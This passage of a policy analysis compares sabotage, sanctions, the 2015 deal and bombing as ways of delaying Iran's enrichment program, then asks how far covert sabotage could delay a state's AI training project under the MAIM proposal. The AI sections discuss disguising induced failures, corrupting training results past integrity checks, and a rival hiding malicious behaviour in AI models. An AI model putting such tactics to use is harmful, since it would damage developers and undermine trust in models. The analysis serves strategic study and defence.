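The step to 60 percent is the strongest evidence that sabotage led Iran to expand its program. Iran had never enriched above 20 percent before. It announced the step on April 13, two days after the explosion, and Rouhani publicly presented it as an answer to the attack. But talks on restoring the deal had just opened in Vienna, and a higher enrichment level gave Iran something to trade. Iran had bargained this way in February 2010, before it knew about Stuxnet. The Intercept notes that when Iran was about to start enriching to 20 percent, its atomic energy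 chief said it would not do so if the West supplied fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

Enriching to 60 percent matters because little work then remains to reach 90 percent. By the figures used earlier, producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from 3.5 percent reactor fuel takes about 1,350 SWU. Starting from 60 percent, with waste at 20 percent, it takes about 56 SWU and some 44 kilograms of material. Iran still has to do the other 1,300 SWU, but it can do that work in advance, under inspection, leaving only a short final step. Even if the April blackout stopped every IR-1 at Natanz for a month, Iran lost less than a third of that amount of work. If Iran would not otherwise have enriched to 60 percent, the explosion may therefore have shortened breakout time more than it lengthened it.

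The stock grew slowly at first. Iran needed about 13 months to accumulate 43 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The IAEA counted 182 kilograms in late October 2024 and 441 on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. About 59 percent of the final stock thus dated from the last seven and a half months, when growth averaged about 34 kilograms a month, compared with about 4 before. The 2021 explosion cannot explain that acceleration, and open conflict is a better explanation for most of the material. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* argues that after October 2023 Iran used its program to discourage diplomatic censure, back up its allies' attacks and deter strikes on its own territory.

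### Newer machines, deeper sites and fewer inspections

By the spring of 2025 Iran had installed more than 10,000 newer centrifuges, compared with about 1,000 at Natanz before the April 2021 explosion. Sabotage gave Iran one more reason to switch from IR-1s, since it had to replace the machines it had lost. But it had been developing the newer, more productive models for years and would have wanted them anyway.

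Sabotage had a clearer effect on where Iran built centrifuges. After the July 2020 blast, Iran started tunneling into a mountain beside Natanz for a new assembly plant. After the drone attack at Karaj in June 2021, it moved production of centrifuge parts to Isfahan, and in 2022 it moved that production underground at Natanz. Fordow doesn't fit this pattern, because Western governments revealed it in September 2009, before anyone had found Stuxnet, and the thick rock above it protects against bombs rather than malware.

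Inspectors lost access in stages. When Iran ended their extra rights in February 2021, they could no longer visit undeclared sites at short notice. Cameras continued to film the workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings. After the Karaj attack, Iran removed the cameras there and suggested that the saboteurs had used them, a claim the IAEA dismissed. It did not agree to replacements until December 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, including those monitoring centrifuge production at other sites.

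The Karaj episode is the only clear case of sabotage reducing inspection. The IAEA board's resolutions and the unlifted sanctions explain more of the other reductions than sabotage does. The bombing of June 2025 did more harm to inspection, since Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA within weeks. By then inspectors had gone three years without knowing how many centrifuges Iran was making, and they could not rule out that some had gone to a site they had never seen.

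## What sabotage cost compared with bombing, sanctions and a deal

Iran's opponents tried to slow its enrichment in four ways: sanctions, sabotage, the 2015 deal and, from June 2025, open bombing. One measure that fits all four is the cost of a month's delay:

cost per month = (direct spending + expected retaliation + access lost) ÷ (months gained − months of speed-up provoked)

Expected retaliation is the harm the target might do in return, multiplied by the chance that it does. Access lost is the cost of replacing the agents, software flaws or inspections that the action used up. Suppose an operation costs $80 million, has a 20 percent chance of provoking $50 million of harm, and uses up access worth $10 million. The total is $100 million. If the operation delays the target by six months but prompts it to take a step that saves one month, the net delay is five months, at a cost of $20 million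 per month. If the target speeds up by as much as it was delayed, the operation gains no time.

The measure leaves out deaths. A month can also mean different things, because breaking centrifuges reduces a plant's output, while removing its uranium lengthens breakout time. The results are precise enough to show order-of-magnitude differences in cost, but not to rank two methods with similar costs.

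### Stuxnet's price

The claim that Stuxnet cost billions comes from a secondhand figure of $1 billion to $2 billion, which former CIA head Hayden reportedly gave one of de Volkskrant's sources. Hayden also spoke to the newspaper himself, but SecurityWeek reports only that he could not confirm the story about the water pump, because the information was still classified.

The two researchers who doubted it were Costin Raiu, formerly of Kaspersky, and Mikko Hypponen of the security company WithSecure. According to a reader's comment under Cluley's blog post *Stuxnet*, Raiu put the code at $20 million in 2005 dollars and the whole operation at $1 billion. The comment relays a social media thread, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests a likely source of confusion, since "developing Stuxnet" could mean writing the program or running the entire campaign.

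The programming itself was cheap. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months, or two and a half to five person-years. Even at $400,000 per person per year, that is no more than $2 million.

Intelligence was the main expense, according to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017). Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, points out that engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down. Hackers can't steal that knowledge from a computer, so someone had to use traditional spying to find out how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges.

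In her *Author's Response to H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review by Brandon Valeriano* (2017), Slayton summarizes her estimate that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defense. She calls these order-of-magnitude figures and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. For example, attackers rarely reveal their false starts, which add to the cost. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. That is a good reason not to generalize from Stuxnet to other cyberattacks, but it doesn't affect the estimate of Stuxnet's own cost.

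Langner estimated that well over half of the total went into concealment, which would be more than $150 million if the total was $300 million. According to the analysis excerpted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), most of the concealment cost came from the valve attack.

The best available estimate is that the sabotage cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The total could reach $1 billion if it includes years of spying and the test centrifuges, but claims of "billions" rely on the top of Hayden's reported range.

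The table below combines these figures with the earlier estimates of delay. It assumes that replacing the lost access would have cost half as much as the operation itself, except in the favorable case, where the attackers had already got what they needed from that access. The retaliation figures are based on the American banks' defense costs and, in the unfavorable case, the casino group's losses.

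| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | $100 million | $300 million | $2 billion |
| Expected retaliation | – | $50 million | $100 million |
| Access lost | – | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Net delay | 24 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Cost per month | $4 million | $100 million | about $1 billion |

The 24-month figure is the Obama administration's highest estimate, and the five-month figure comes from the inspectors' counts. Slayton put the setback at fewer than three months, so the unfavorable case is slightly generous to Stuxnet. If Barzashka is right that there was no setback, Stuxnet's cost per month of delay can't be calculated.

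The explosion of April 2021 may even have a negative result on this measure, if it prompted Iran's step to 60 percent.

### Sanctions and the deal

Slayton estimated that the United States and Iran each valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year, and she discusses the revenue both gave up over it. If that figure roughly matches the trade American companies lost, sanctions cost the United States about $800 million a month. The Treasury did not pay this, which may be why sanctions are often treated as cheap. Iran lost more relative to the size of its economy. In 2015 Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said that economy was 15 to 20 percent smaller than it would have been without the sanctions of the previous few years.

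Sanctions did not stop enrichment. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and more than 18,000 by November 2013. The expansion of Natanz did fall roughly 30 months behind its 2009 pace. Even if sanctions caused all of that delay, at $10 billion a year for seven years they cost $2.3 billion for each month gained.

That comparison understates the value of sanctions in one respect, because they also gave Washington something to trade. Under the 2015 deal, which took effect in January 2016, Iran got sanctions relief in return for limits on its program. The deal capped its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and limited it to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching at Natanz.

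The effect on breakout time can be checked with the figures used earlier:

- Before the deal, Iran had ample 3.5 percent uranium, so 25 kilograms of bomb material required about 1,350 SWU. Half of its 18,000 centrifuges, at 0.8 SWU each, could do that in a little over two months.
- Under the deal, the permitted stock was enough for less than 7 kilograms of bomb material. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, for a total of about 3,800 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges could perform about 4,050 SWU a year, so the job would take around 11 months.

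This agrees well with the Obama administration's claim that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about 42 months, until July 2019. That is a cautious estimate of the delay, because an interim agreement had already frozen much of the program from January 2014 and Iran needed time to rebuild after 2019. The estimate assumes that Iran would otherwise have kept expanding the program.

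The IAEA expected the extra inspections to cost about €9 million a year, or less than $1 million a month. The release of Iran's frozen money abroad was a larger possible cost. Lew thought Iran could freely use about $50 billion of it, and critics feared that Iran would spend the money on missiles and armed groups. If every dollar is counted as harm, the deal cost about $1.2 billion a month, or about $120 million if only a tenth is counted. Including the cost of the seven years of sanctions that preceded the deal would add about $1.7 billion a month.

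Unlike sabotage and bombing, the deal gave inspectors more access, but it was easy to undo. Iran had stored about 13,000 centrifuges instead of destroying them, the limits were due to expire in stages, and an American president could withdraw, as Trump did in 2018.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and nine days later American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. The 12-day campaign killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by the Iranian government's count, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel. The governor of Israel's central bank estimated that the campaign cost Israel about $6 billion, not including American spending.

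A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months, but in July 2025 the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Counting only Israel's costs, each month of delay cost $250 million if the delay was two years, or $2 billion if it was three months.

The damage to the plants was severe, and Iran is not known to have resumed enrichment. But inspectors have lost track of 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. A single surviving cascade of 164 IR-1 centrifuges could do the 56 SWU of enrichment needed for one bomb in about five months, and 164 IR-2ms could do it in about four weeks, though Iran would still have to build the weapon. The strikes may therefore have delayed industrial enrichment by years but a first bomb by much less, if Iran can recover the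 material and has a working cascade.

The most worrying place is Isfahan, where Iran had declared a new enrichment plant the day before the attack. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was targeted, but a senior diplomat told Reuters in November 2026 that its location and condition were still unknown.

### The war of 2026 and its unfinished end

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf. The Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil, was largely blocked. Xinhua's *UN chief calls on U.S., Iran to resume negotiations* (2026) reports the UN's concern about energy prices, limited fertilizer supplies and blocked humanitarian goods.

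The war was by far the most expensive way to slow enrichment. The world uses some 100 million barrels of oil a day, so a $10 rise in the price costs buyers about $1 billion a day, more than three times the middle estimate of Stuxnet's cost. Most of that money goes to other countries' oil producers and is not lost. The war also added little delay to enrichment, because the plants were already in ruins, though it may have delayed work on a weapon itself, and its sponsors had other aims.

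Fighting paused in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Washington was seeking the kind of deal it had abandoned in 2018.

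Renewed escalation then stalled the talks. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that days of Iranian talks with Qatari mediators in early November had changed the proposals but brought no breakthrough. It still called the conflict an "eight-month war." Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported further diplomacy a week later. On November 19, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran restore inspectors' access.

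In early December the war was still not formally over. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for American acceptance of civilian enrichment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. On December 6 Iran's mission in Vienna said no binding treaty limits enrichment to 3 percent, as Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) reports. After two bombing campaigns, the governments were again arguing over whether and how far Iran may enrich.

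| Method | Main costs counted | Effect on the program | Delay | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | $100 million to $2 billion, plus retaliation and lost access | About 1,000 centrifuges removed, some of which would have failed anyway | Probably 3 to 6 months; published estimates run from none to years | $4 million to $1 billion; middle case $100 million |
| Sanctions, 2006–2013 | About $70 billion in lost American trade | Materials harder to buy | At most 30 months, shared with other causes | $2.3 billion or more |
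| 2015 deal | Inspections; up to $50 billion released to Iran | Uranium stock cut, about 13,000 centrifuges stored | About 42 months | Under $1 million to $1.2 billion, excluding earlier sanctions |
| June 2025 strikes | At least $6 billion | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | A few months to two years | $250 million to $2 billion |
| 2026 war | Much larger, including a largely blocked strait | Little new damage to enrichment plants | Little added | Highest |

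Sabotage looks cheaper than bombing on the middle estimates, but the cost ranges overlap. Stuxnet delayed Iran's program by only a few months. Its attackers could not have extended the delay to 42 months by spending ten times as much, because the method stopped working once Iran found it.

### How sabotage can replace a war

If sabotage averts a war, the money it saves could matter more than the months it delays Iran's program. The political scientist Peter Schram has modeled when sabotage should avert a war. He uses "hassling" to mean limited force, short of war, that degrades a rival's growing capability, and he counts Stuxnet as an example.

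*Hassling* (Schram 2021) starts from a familiar problem in the theory of war. A state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a rival may prefer to fight before losing its advantage. Schram finds that weakening the growing state can remove the reason to fight and leave both sides better off. He applies the idea to Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, American operations against Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014.

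In an example with invented numbers, two states, an attacker and its target, are competing for influence worth 100 points. The target would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and a 70 percent chance once its program is finished. Whoever won, the target would lose 20 points by fighting and the attacker would lose 10.

- If the attacker goes to war now, it can expect 70 points less its costs of 10, or 60. The target gets 30 − 20 = 10.
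- If it lets the program finish, the target can demand what it would expect from a war, which is 70 − 20 = 50. The attacker is left with 50, so it prefers to fight now.
- Suppose instead that sabotage costing 15 points cuts the target's future chance of winning to 40 percent. The target can then demand only 20. The attacker gets 80 − 15 = 65.

The attacker gets 65 points from sabotage and 60 from war, while the target gets 20 and 10, so both prefer sabotage. This result depends on sabotage being effective and taking little from the attacker's payoff. If it took 25 points for the same damage, the attacker would get 55 and choose war.

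### How skill at sabotage can backfire

In that example the size of the program was fixed. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) lets the target choose how far to expand its program, knowing that its rival may respond with sabotage or war. The rival is publicly known to have used sabotage before, but only the rival knows how willing it is to do so again.

In Schram's model, the attacker prefers war once the program exceeds a certain size. That limit equals both sides' costs of war plus F/4, where F measures how capable and willing the attacker is to sabotage. Sabotage of intensity h costs the attacker h²/F, so its best choice is h = F/2, which gives it a net benefit of F/4. In the example above, F was 60, so the limit was 20 + 10 + 15 = 45, and the program, at 40 points, was below it. Without sabotage, the limit would have been 30.

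The target wants the largest program it can get away with. It can play safe by staying within the limit of a reluctant attacker, who would turn to war sooner, or go up to the limit of a willing one and risk war if the attacker is reluctant. Schram's two numerical examples, converted here to a 100-point scale, show how a better public record of sabotage can hurt the attacker. In both examples, war does 40 points of damage to the target and 10 to the attacker.

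| | Reluctant attacker's limit | Willing attacker's limit | Program the target chooses | Chance of war | Willing attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emboldening, before | 62.5 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 45 |
| Emboldening, after | 65 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 20% | 40 |
| Predictability, before | 62.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Predictability, after | 70 | 77.5 | 70 | 0 | 47.5 |

In the emboldening case, the target thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is willing. Before the improvement, playing safe is worth 39.5 points to the target and gambling is worth 36, so it plays safe. Afterward, a willing attacker would tolerate a far larger program because it could sabotage the program so effectively. Playing safe is then worth 17 points and gambling 24, so the target gambles, with a one-in-five chance of war.

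In the predictability case, the two kinds of attacker are equally likely. The improvement mostly affects the reluctant one, so the two attackers' limits move closer together. The target can enlarge its program from 62.5 to 70 without risking war. A willing attacker loses much of the benefit it had gained from the target's fear that it might be reluctant.

Schram's main evidence for emboldening comes from Iraq. After American air strikes in 1998, Saddam Hussein kept refusing to readmit weapons inspectors. He later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another strike, and that he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. Recordings of his earlier discussions with advisers show that they expected air strikes rather than an invasion. Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at limited strikes.

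In the model, better sabotage doesn't always backfire. If it could wreck any program almost effortlessly, the target might not bother to start one. And if an improvement in sabotage also makes the attacker better at war, at least one type of attacker is no worse off. The agents Israel recruited inside Iran helped with an air campaign, while Stuxnet did not.

There is no Iranian equivalent of Saddam's interview. Iran knew from 2010 that its opponents were good at sabotage, and when it later enriched to 60 percent, it may have expected more explosions rather than a war. But *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* suggests that until about April 2024 Iran's leaders probably thought being close to a bomb protected them. Their own program, rather than their enemies' skill at sabotage, may have emboldened them.

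### Did sabotage prevent a war or postpone one?

The case that sabotage gained useful time starts with the delay between 2008, when Israel sought the means to attack Iran's nuclear sites, and 2025, when it first bombed them. In between, Iran accepted a deal that cut its program back further than any sabotage had. A Council on Foreign Relations review of Zetter's book on Stuxnet reports the argument that the cyberattacks may have prevented an armed attack and perhaps made room for negotiations. Schram's first model shows that this reasoning is at least coherent.

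If Stuxnet cost $300 million and a war like that of June 2025 costs Israel $6 billion, the operation would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of such a war by only five percentage points, even if it did not delay Iran's enrichment program at all.

It is hard to show that sabotage prevented an Israeli strike, because Washington's refusal to equip one may have done so instead. Sabotage also did not keep the program small until diplomats could deal with it. Iran had more than twice as many centrifuges when it reached the interim agreement of 2013 as it had before Stuxnet became public.

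Those who think sabotage only postponed war can point to the newer centrifuges, underground workshops and 60 percent enriched uranium that Iran had by June 2025. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably increased Iran's resolve to enrich. The Cato Institute argues more generally that states respond to cyberattacks with defiance or counterattacks rather than surrender. The best evidence for this view is that Iran began enriching to 60 percent after the explosion at Natanz.

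But Iran built up most of that uranium later, during open conflict with Israel. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* also argues that Iran's program provoked the attack it was meant to deter, and that Iran was quietly moving closer to a weapon in 2024 as its other defenses failed. On that account, the war resulted from Iran's strategy and its losses in the region, and would be hard to blame on Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010.

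The two periods of sabotage should probably be judged differently. Stuxnet gained a few months with modest drawbacks, may have helped to restrain Israel, and did not prevent a deal. The April 2021 explosion endangered talks on restoring that deal and may have brought a bomb closer. The largest loss of time came from the US withdrawal from the deal in 2018, when its limits were still holding, rather than from sabotage.

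## How far covert sabotage could delay an AI computing project

Some analysts expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects much as the United States and Israel sabotaged Natanz. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based a proposal on this expectation with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and a state that expected this would hold back.

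MAIM works only if sabotage can delay a large AI project for long enough to matter. By the best reading of the inspectors' counts, sabotage at Natanz delayed enrichment by months. Most of the differences between a data center and an enrichment plant make recovery faster for the data center.

### What MAIM would target, and when

The targets are large AI development projects that depend on data centers full of specialized chips. The proposal concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

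The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

The possible attacks range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that physical strikes are meant as a last resort. Covert sabotage might degrade a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it can do. Under the March proposal, states would also keep sabotage possible and limited by telling each other which steps would provoke which response, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what goes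 on inside them.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think sabotage would be feasible. The data centers cost billions of dollars, and their size and heat make them hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

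Only the claim about chip supply includes an estimate of the delay, and blocking that supply would attack a whole industry, probably including some of the attacker's own suppliers. The other reasons show that an attacker could reach a project, but not how long the attacker could stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, where getting into the plant did not cause a long delay.

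### The critics and the reply

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds it weaker in almost every respect. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Its rivals might not see a hidden or scattered project, or might not believe that AI threatened them. An attacker would also risk escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

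They also doubt that the attacks would work. Cyberattacks alone might not stop AI development, the owners could rebuild destroyed data centers, and training could move to another site.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he later wrote alone, Mazarr repeated their view that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that recursive AI self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond.

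Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked, because the sabotage itself removes the threat. They argue that vague limits can still deter, and that small early attacks would show a rival where the limits lie. A state determined to press on would have to divert money from research to protection. They also say that many of the dangers their critics describe, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

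The reply handles the nuclear comparison well but covers recovery less thoroughly. Protecting a data center against a determined state may take years, but restarting after an attack mainly requires spare machines and a saved copy of the work.

RAND's more recent work emphasizes recovery more. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making America's AI industry more resilient rather than trying to slow anyone down. Mazarr suggests dispersing and concealing parts of that industry. If states follow this advice, sabotage will cause shorter delays than it would today. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance could eventually make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of missiles.

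States might attempt sabotage even if it gained them little. In the simplest model from RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other.

The only published probability comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, and multiplies three judgments:

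- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- a 60 percent chance that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down

The result is about 25 percent. Without the last step, which concerns America's response, the chance of an attack that causes a six-month delay is 42 percent. But Delaney counts everything from cyberattacks to missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and allows for a whole campaign, so the chance that a single covert operation would cause such a delay must be much lower.

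### How training runs recover from ordinary failures

Large training runs often break down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most of the confirmed or suspected causes were hardware problems. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and of the run's progress, so when something fails, engineers or an automatic system can replace the faulty machine and resume from the last checkpoint. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during the run. Automation had improved quickly since Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips, when hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months.

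Chips seem to fail about as often as Iran's centrifuges did. Chip problems caused 58.7 percent of Meta's unexpected stops, or about 246. If each stop involved a different chip, 1.5 percent of the chips failed in 54 days. That is about 10 percent a year, the same as the estimate for the IR-1 centrifuge. Some of Meta's chips may have needed only a restart, so the true rate of loss was probably lower.

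Suppose an AI training run needs 90 days of useful training but takes 100 because failures waste 10 percent of the time. If a saboteur doubled the number of failures, roughly as Stuxnet seems to have done with centrifuge breakage at Natanz, failures would waste 20 percent and the run would take 112.5 days. To add three months, the saboteur would have to raise failures to more than five times the usual number, or about 40 stops a day, which is too many to pass for bad luck.

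Slow sabotage disguised as wear works less well against a data center than it did at Natanz, because the developer of a large model logs every time training stops and has a strong financial reason to find the cause.

The equipment around the chips also fails. According to a summary in the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), the uneven power demands of AI are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling units early. An unexplained breakdown in this equipment would not by itself point to sabotage. It could also take longer to fix than a chip failure, since the owner may have few spares for large electrical equipment.

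### Natanz and a compute project compared

| Feature | Natanz, about 2009 | A large AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One main plant | One or a few for a single training run; many more in the country |
| Scarce parts | Special steel and other materials that sanctions made hard to buy | Advanced chips from very few makers, and heavy electrical equipment |
| Replacement | Iran built its own centrifuges and swapped out about 1,000 in some six months | Spare chips within hours; a new site in many months or years |
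| Saved progress | Enriched uranium, a physical stock that nobody can copy | Checkpoints, which the developer can copy to other sites |
| Ordinary failures | Up to 10 percent of centrifuges a year | Perhaps 10 percent of chips a year |
| View from outside | Inspectors counted machines every few months | Buildings are easy to see, the work inside is not |
| Knowledge | Engineers and drawings | Engineers, code and published research |

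Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz but left the uranium they had already enriched, so Iran lost only future output. An AI developer's checkpoints are even safer than that uranium, because an attacker who destroys one copy may have missed another. But a spy who copies a checkpoint can take away the developer's lead without damaging anything. Hendrycks and Khoja's side of the debate sometimes counts such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals.

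An AI computing project looks most vulnerable when it has to replace hardware. A developer can swap a failed chip for a spare, but it can't easily replace tens of thousands at once when every competitor is trying to buy them too. Iran also ran short of materials, but it made its own centrifuges and had thousands it was not using.

The number of sites matters in a different way from how Mazarr uses it, because how many a saboteur must hit depends on the goal. Stopping one training run does not require hitting hundreds of targets, since most of the chips for a run sit in a small number of places. Holding back a whole country does, because other companies would carry on, whereas Iran had only one enrichment program.

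Outsiders can find large data centers but can learn little about progress from them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats chips, computing power and data centers as the main things a rival can watch. An improved training method might raise a model's abilities without changing any of them, so a rival would also find it hard to tell whether sabotage had worked. Analysts still disagree about Stuxnet's effect, even with inspectors' counts of Iran's centrifuges. A rival sabotaging an AI project would have no such counts and would need sources inside the company.

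Frequent changes also make an AI project harder to sabotage. Stuxnet's creators could spend about two years preparing because Iran's centrifuge cascades stayed much the same. AI developers change their software and hardware far more often, so detailed knowledge of a project goes out of date quickly. Spies with lasting access to a company could keep up, but a weapon as closely tailored as Stuxnet might be useless by the time it was ready.

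### Data centers in the 2026 war

The war with Iran provided the first real evidence of what happens when a state damages large data centers. In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, this was the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, and Iran very probably chose the Emirati sites deliberately.

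The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and power supply, and water from firefighting did further damage. Heise online's *After drone attack* reports that after two months, AWS expected repairs to take several more months. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran hit the Bahrain site again with a missile in July. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by mid-September, AWS had given up on recovering anything stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS was still replacing equipment and had no date for restoring service.

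AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, but it did not say how long this took. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can switch if one fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Customers could recover only if they had copies outside the damaged sites.

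An American-Israeli strike on April 6 damaged a data center at Tehran's Sharif University that supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, responded that Iranian knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs," Middle East Eye reported. Aref had reason to play down the damage, but he was right that the researchers' skills did not depend on the building.

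Six months is probably too long an estimate for a single covert attack, because missiles and drones do more damage than a hidden operation usually can, and repair crews in these cases had to work in a war zone. But an AI developer would find it much harder to move a training run that needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips than an ordinary business would find it to move to another region. Justin Copie, whose company works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. A developer with several large sites could prioritize the interrupted run and postpone other work, but one with a single large site might face a delay as long as the one in AWS's Bahrain region.

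The attacks may also make later sabotage harder. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says the Emirates are considering building data centers underground, much as Iran moved centrifuge production into tunnels after the explosions of 2020 and 2021.

### Corrupting results without stopping the machines

A saboteur could instead leave the machines running and make their results worse. Fast16, the malware that falsified simulations of a nuclear weapon, relied on engineers having no real explosion to compare with their calculations. AI developers constantly test their models on problems with known answers, both during and after training, so a serious loss of ability would show up within days or weeks.

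They also look for chips that produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This happens even without sabotage, and Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected stops to it. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training at that scale every week or two. Its engineers traced them by repeating calculations and comparing the results, and by checking idle machines. These methods would also catch some deliberate tampering, though a program designed to avoid them would be harder to find.

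Part of the logic of Fast16 still applies despite all this testing, because testing a model can't show how good it would have been without sabotage. If sabotage made a model slightly worse, its developers might blame their data or a disappointing new idea, just as Iran's engineers blamed their centrifuges. But the delay would also be slight. A developer that lost 5 percent of a year's normal progress would fall about 18 days behind. A much larger loss would delay the project for longer, but it would also prompt engineers to look for the cause.

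Saved copies help less against corruption than against a breakdown, because engineers must know which copies are sound. Suppose someone starts corrupting a 90-day run on day 40, and engineers discover it on day 60. They lose 20 days if they can tell when the corruption began and go back to the copy from day 40, but if they can't, they may have to start again and lose all 60. They will probably also spend weeks checking other projects, much as Iran shut down whole cascades to look for sabotage.

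The most damaging result might be a model that passed its tests but still could not be trusted. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious behavior in American models, or announce that it had, which might make the United States hesitate to use them for military purposes. This would delay a model's use more than its development. An announcement alone would have less effect over time if searches found nothing, although no search could completely rule out a hidden flaw.

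Sabotage of an AI project would probably be discovered sooner than Fast16 was, because AI helped uncover Fast16's purpose and AI developers have more access to that kind of help than anyone else.

### A judgment on the likely delay

No state is known to have covertly set back a leading AI project, so any estimate has to come from failure records, the 2026 strikes and the comparison with Natanz. The ranges below are judgments of how long a single covert operation could delay a well-funded developer that keeps copies of its work at more than one site.

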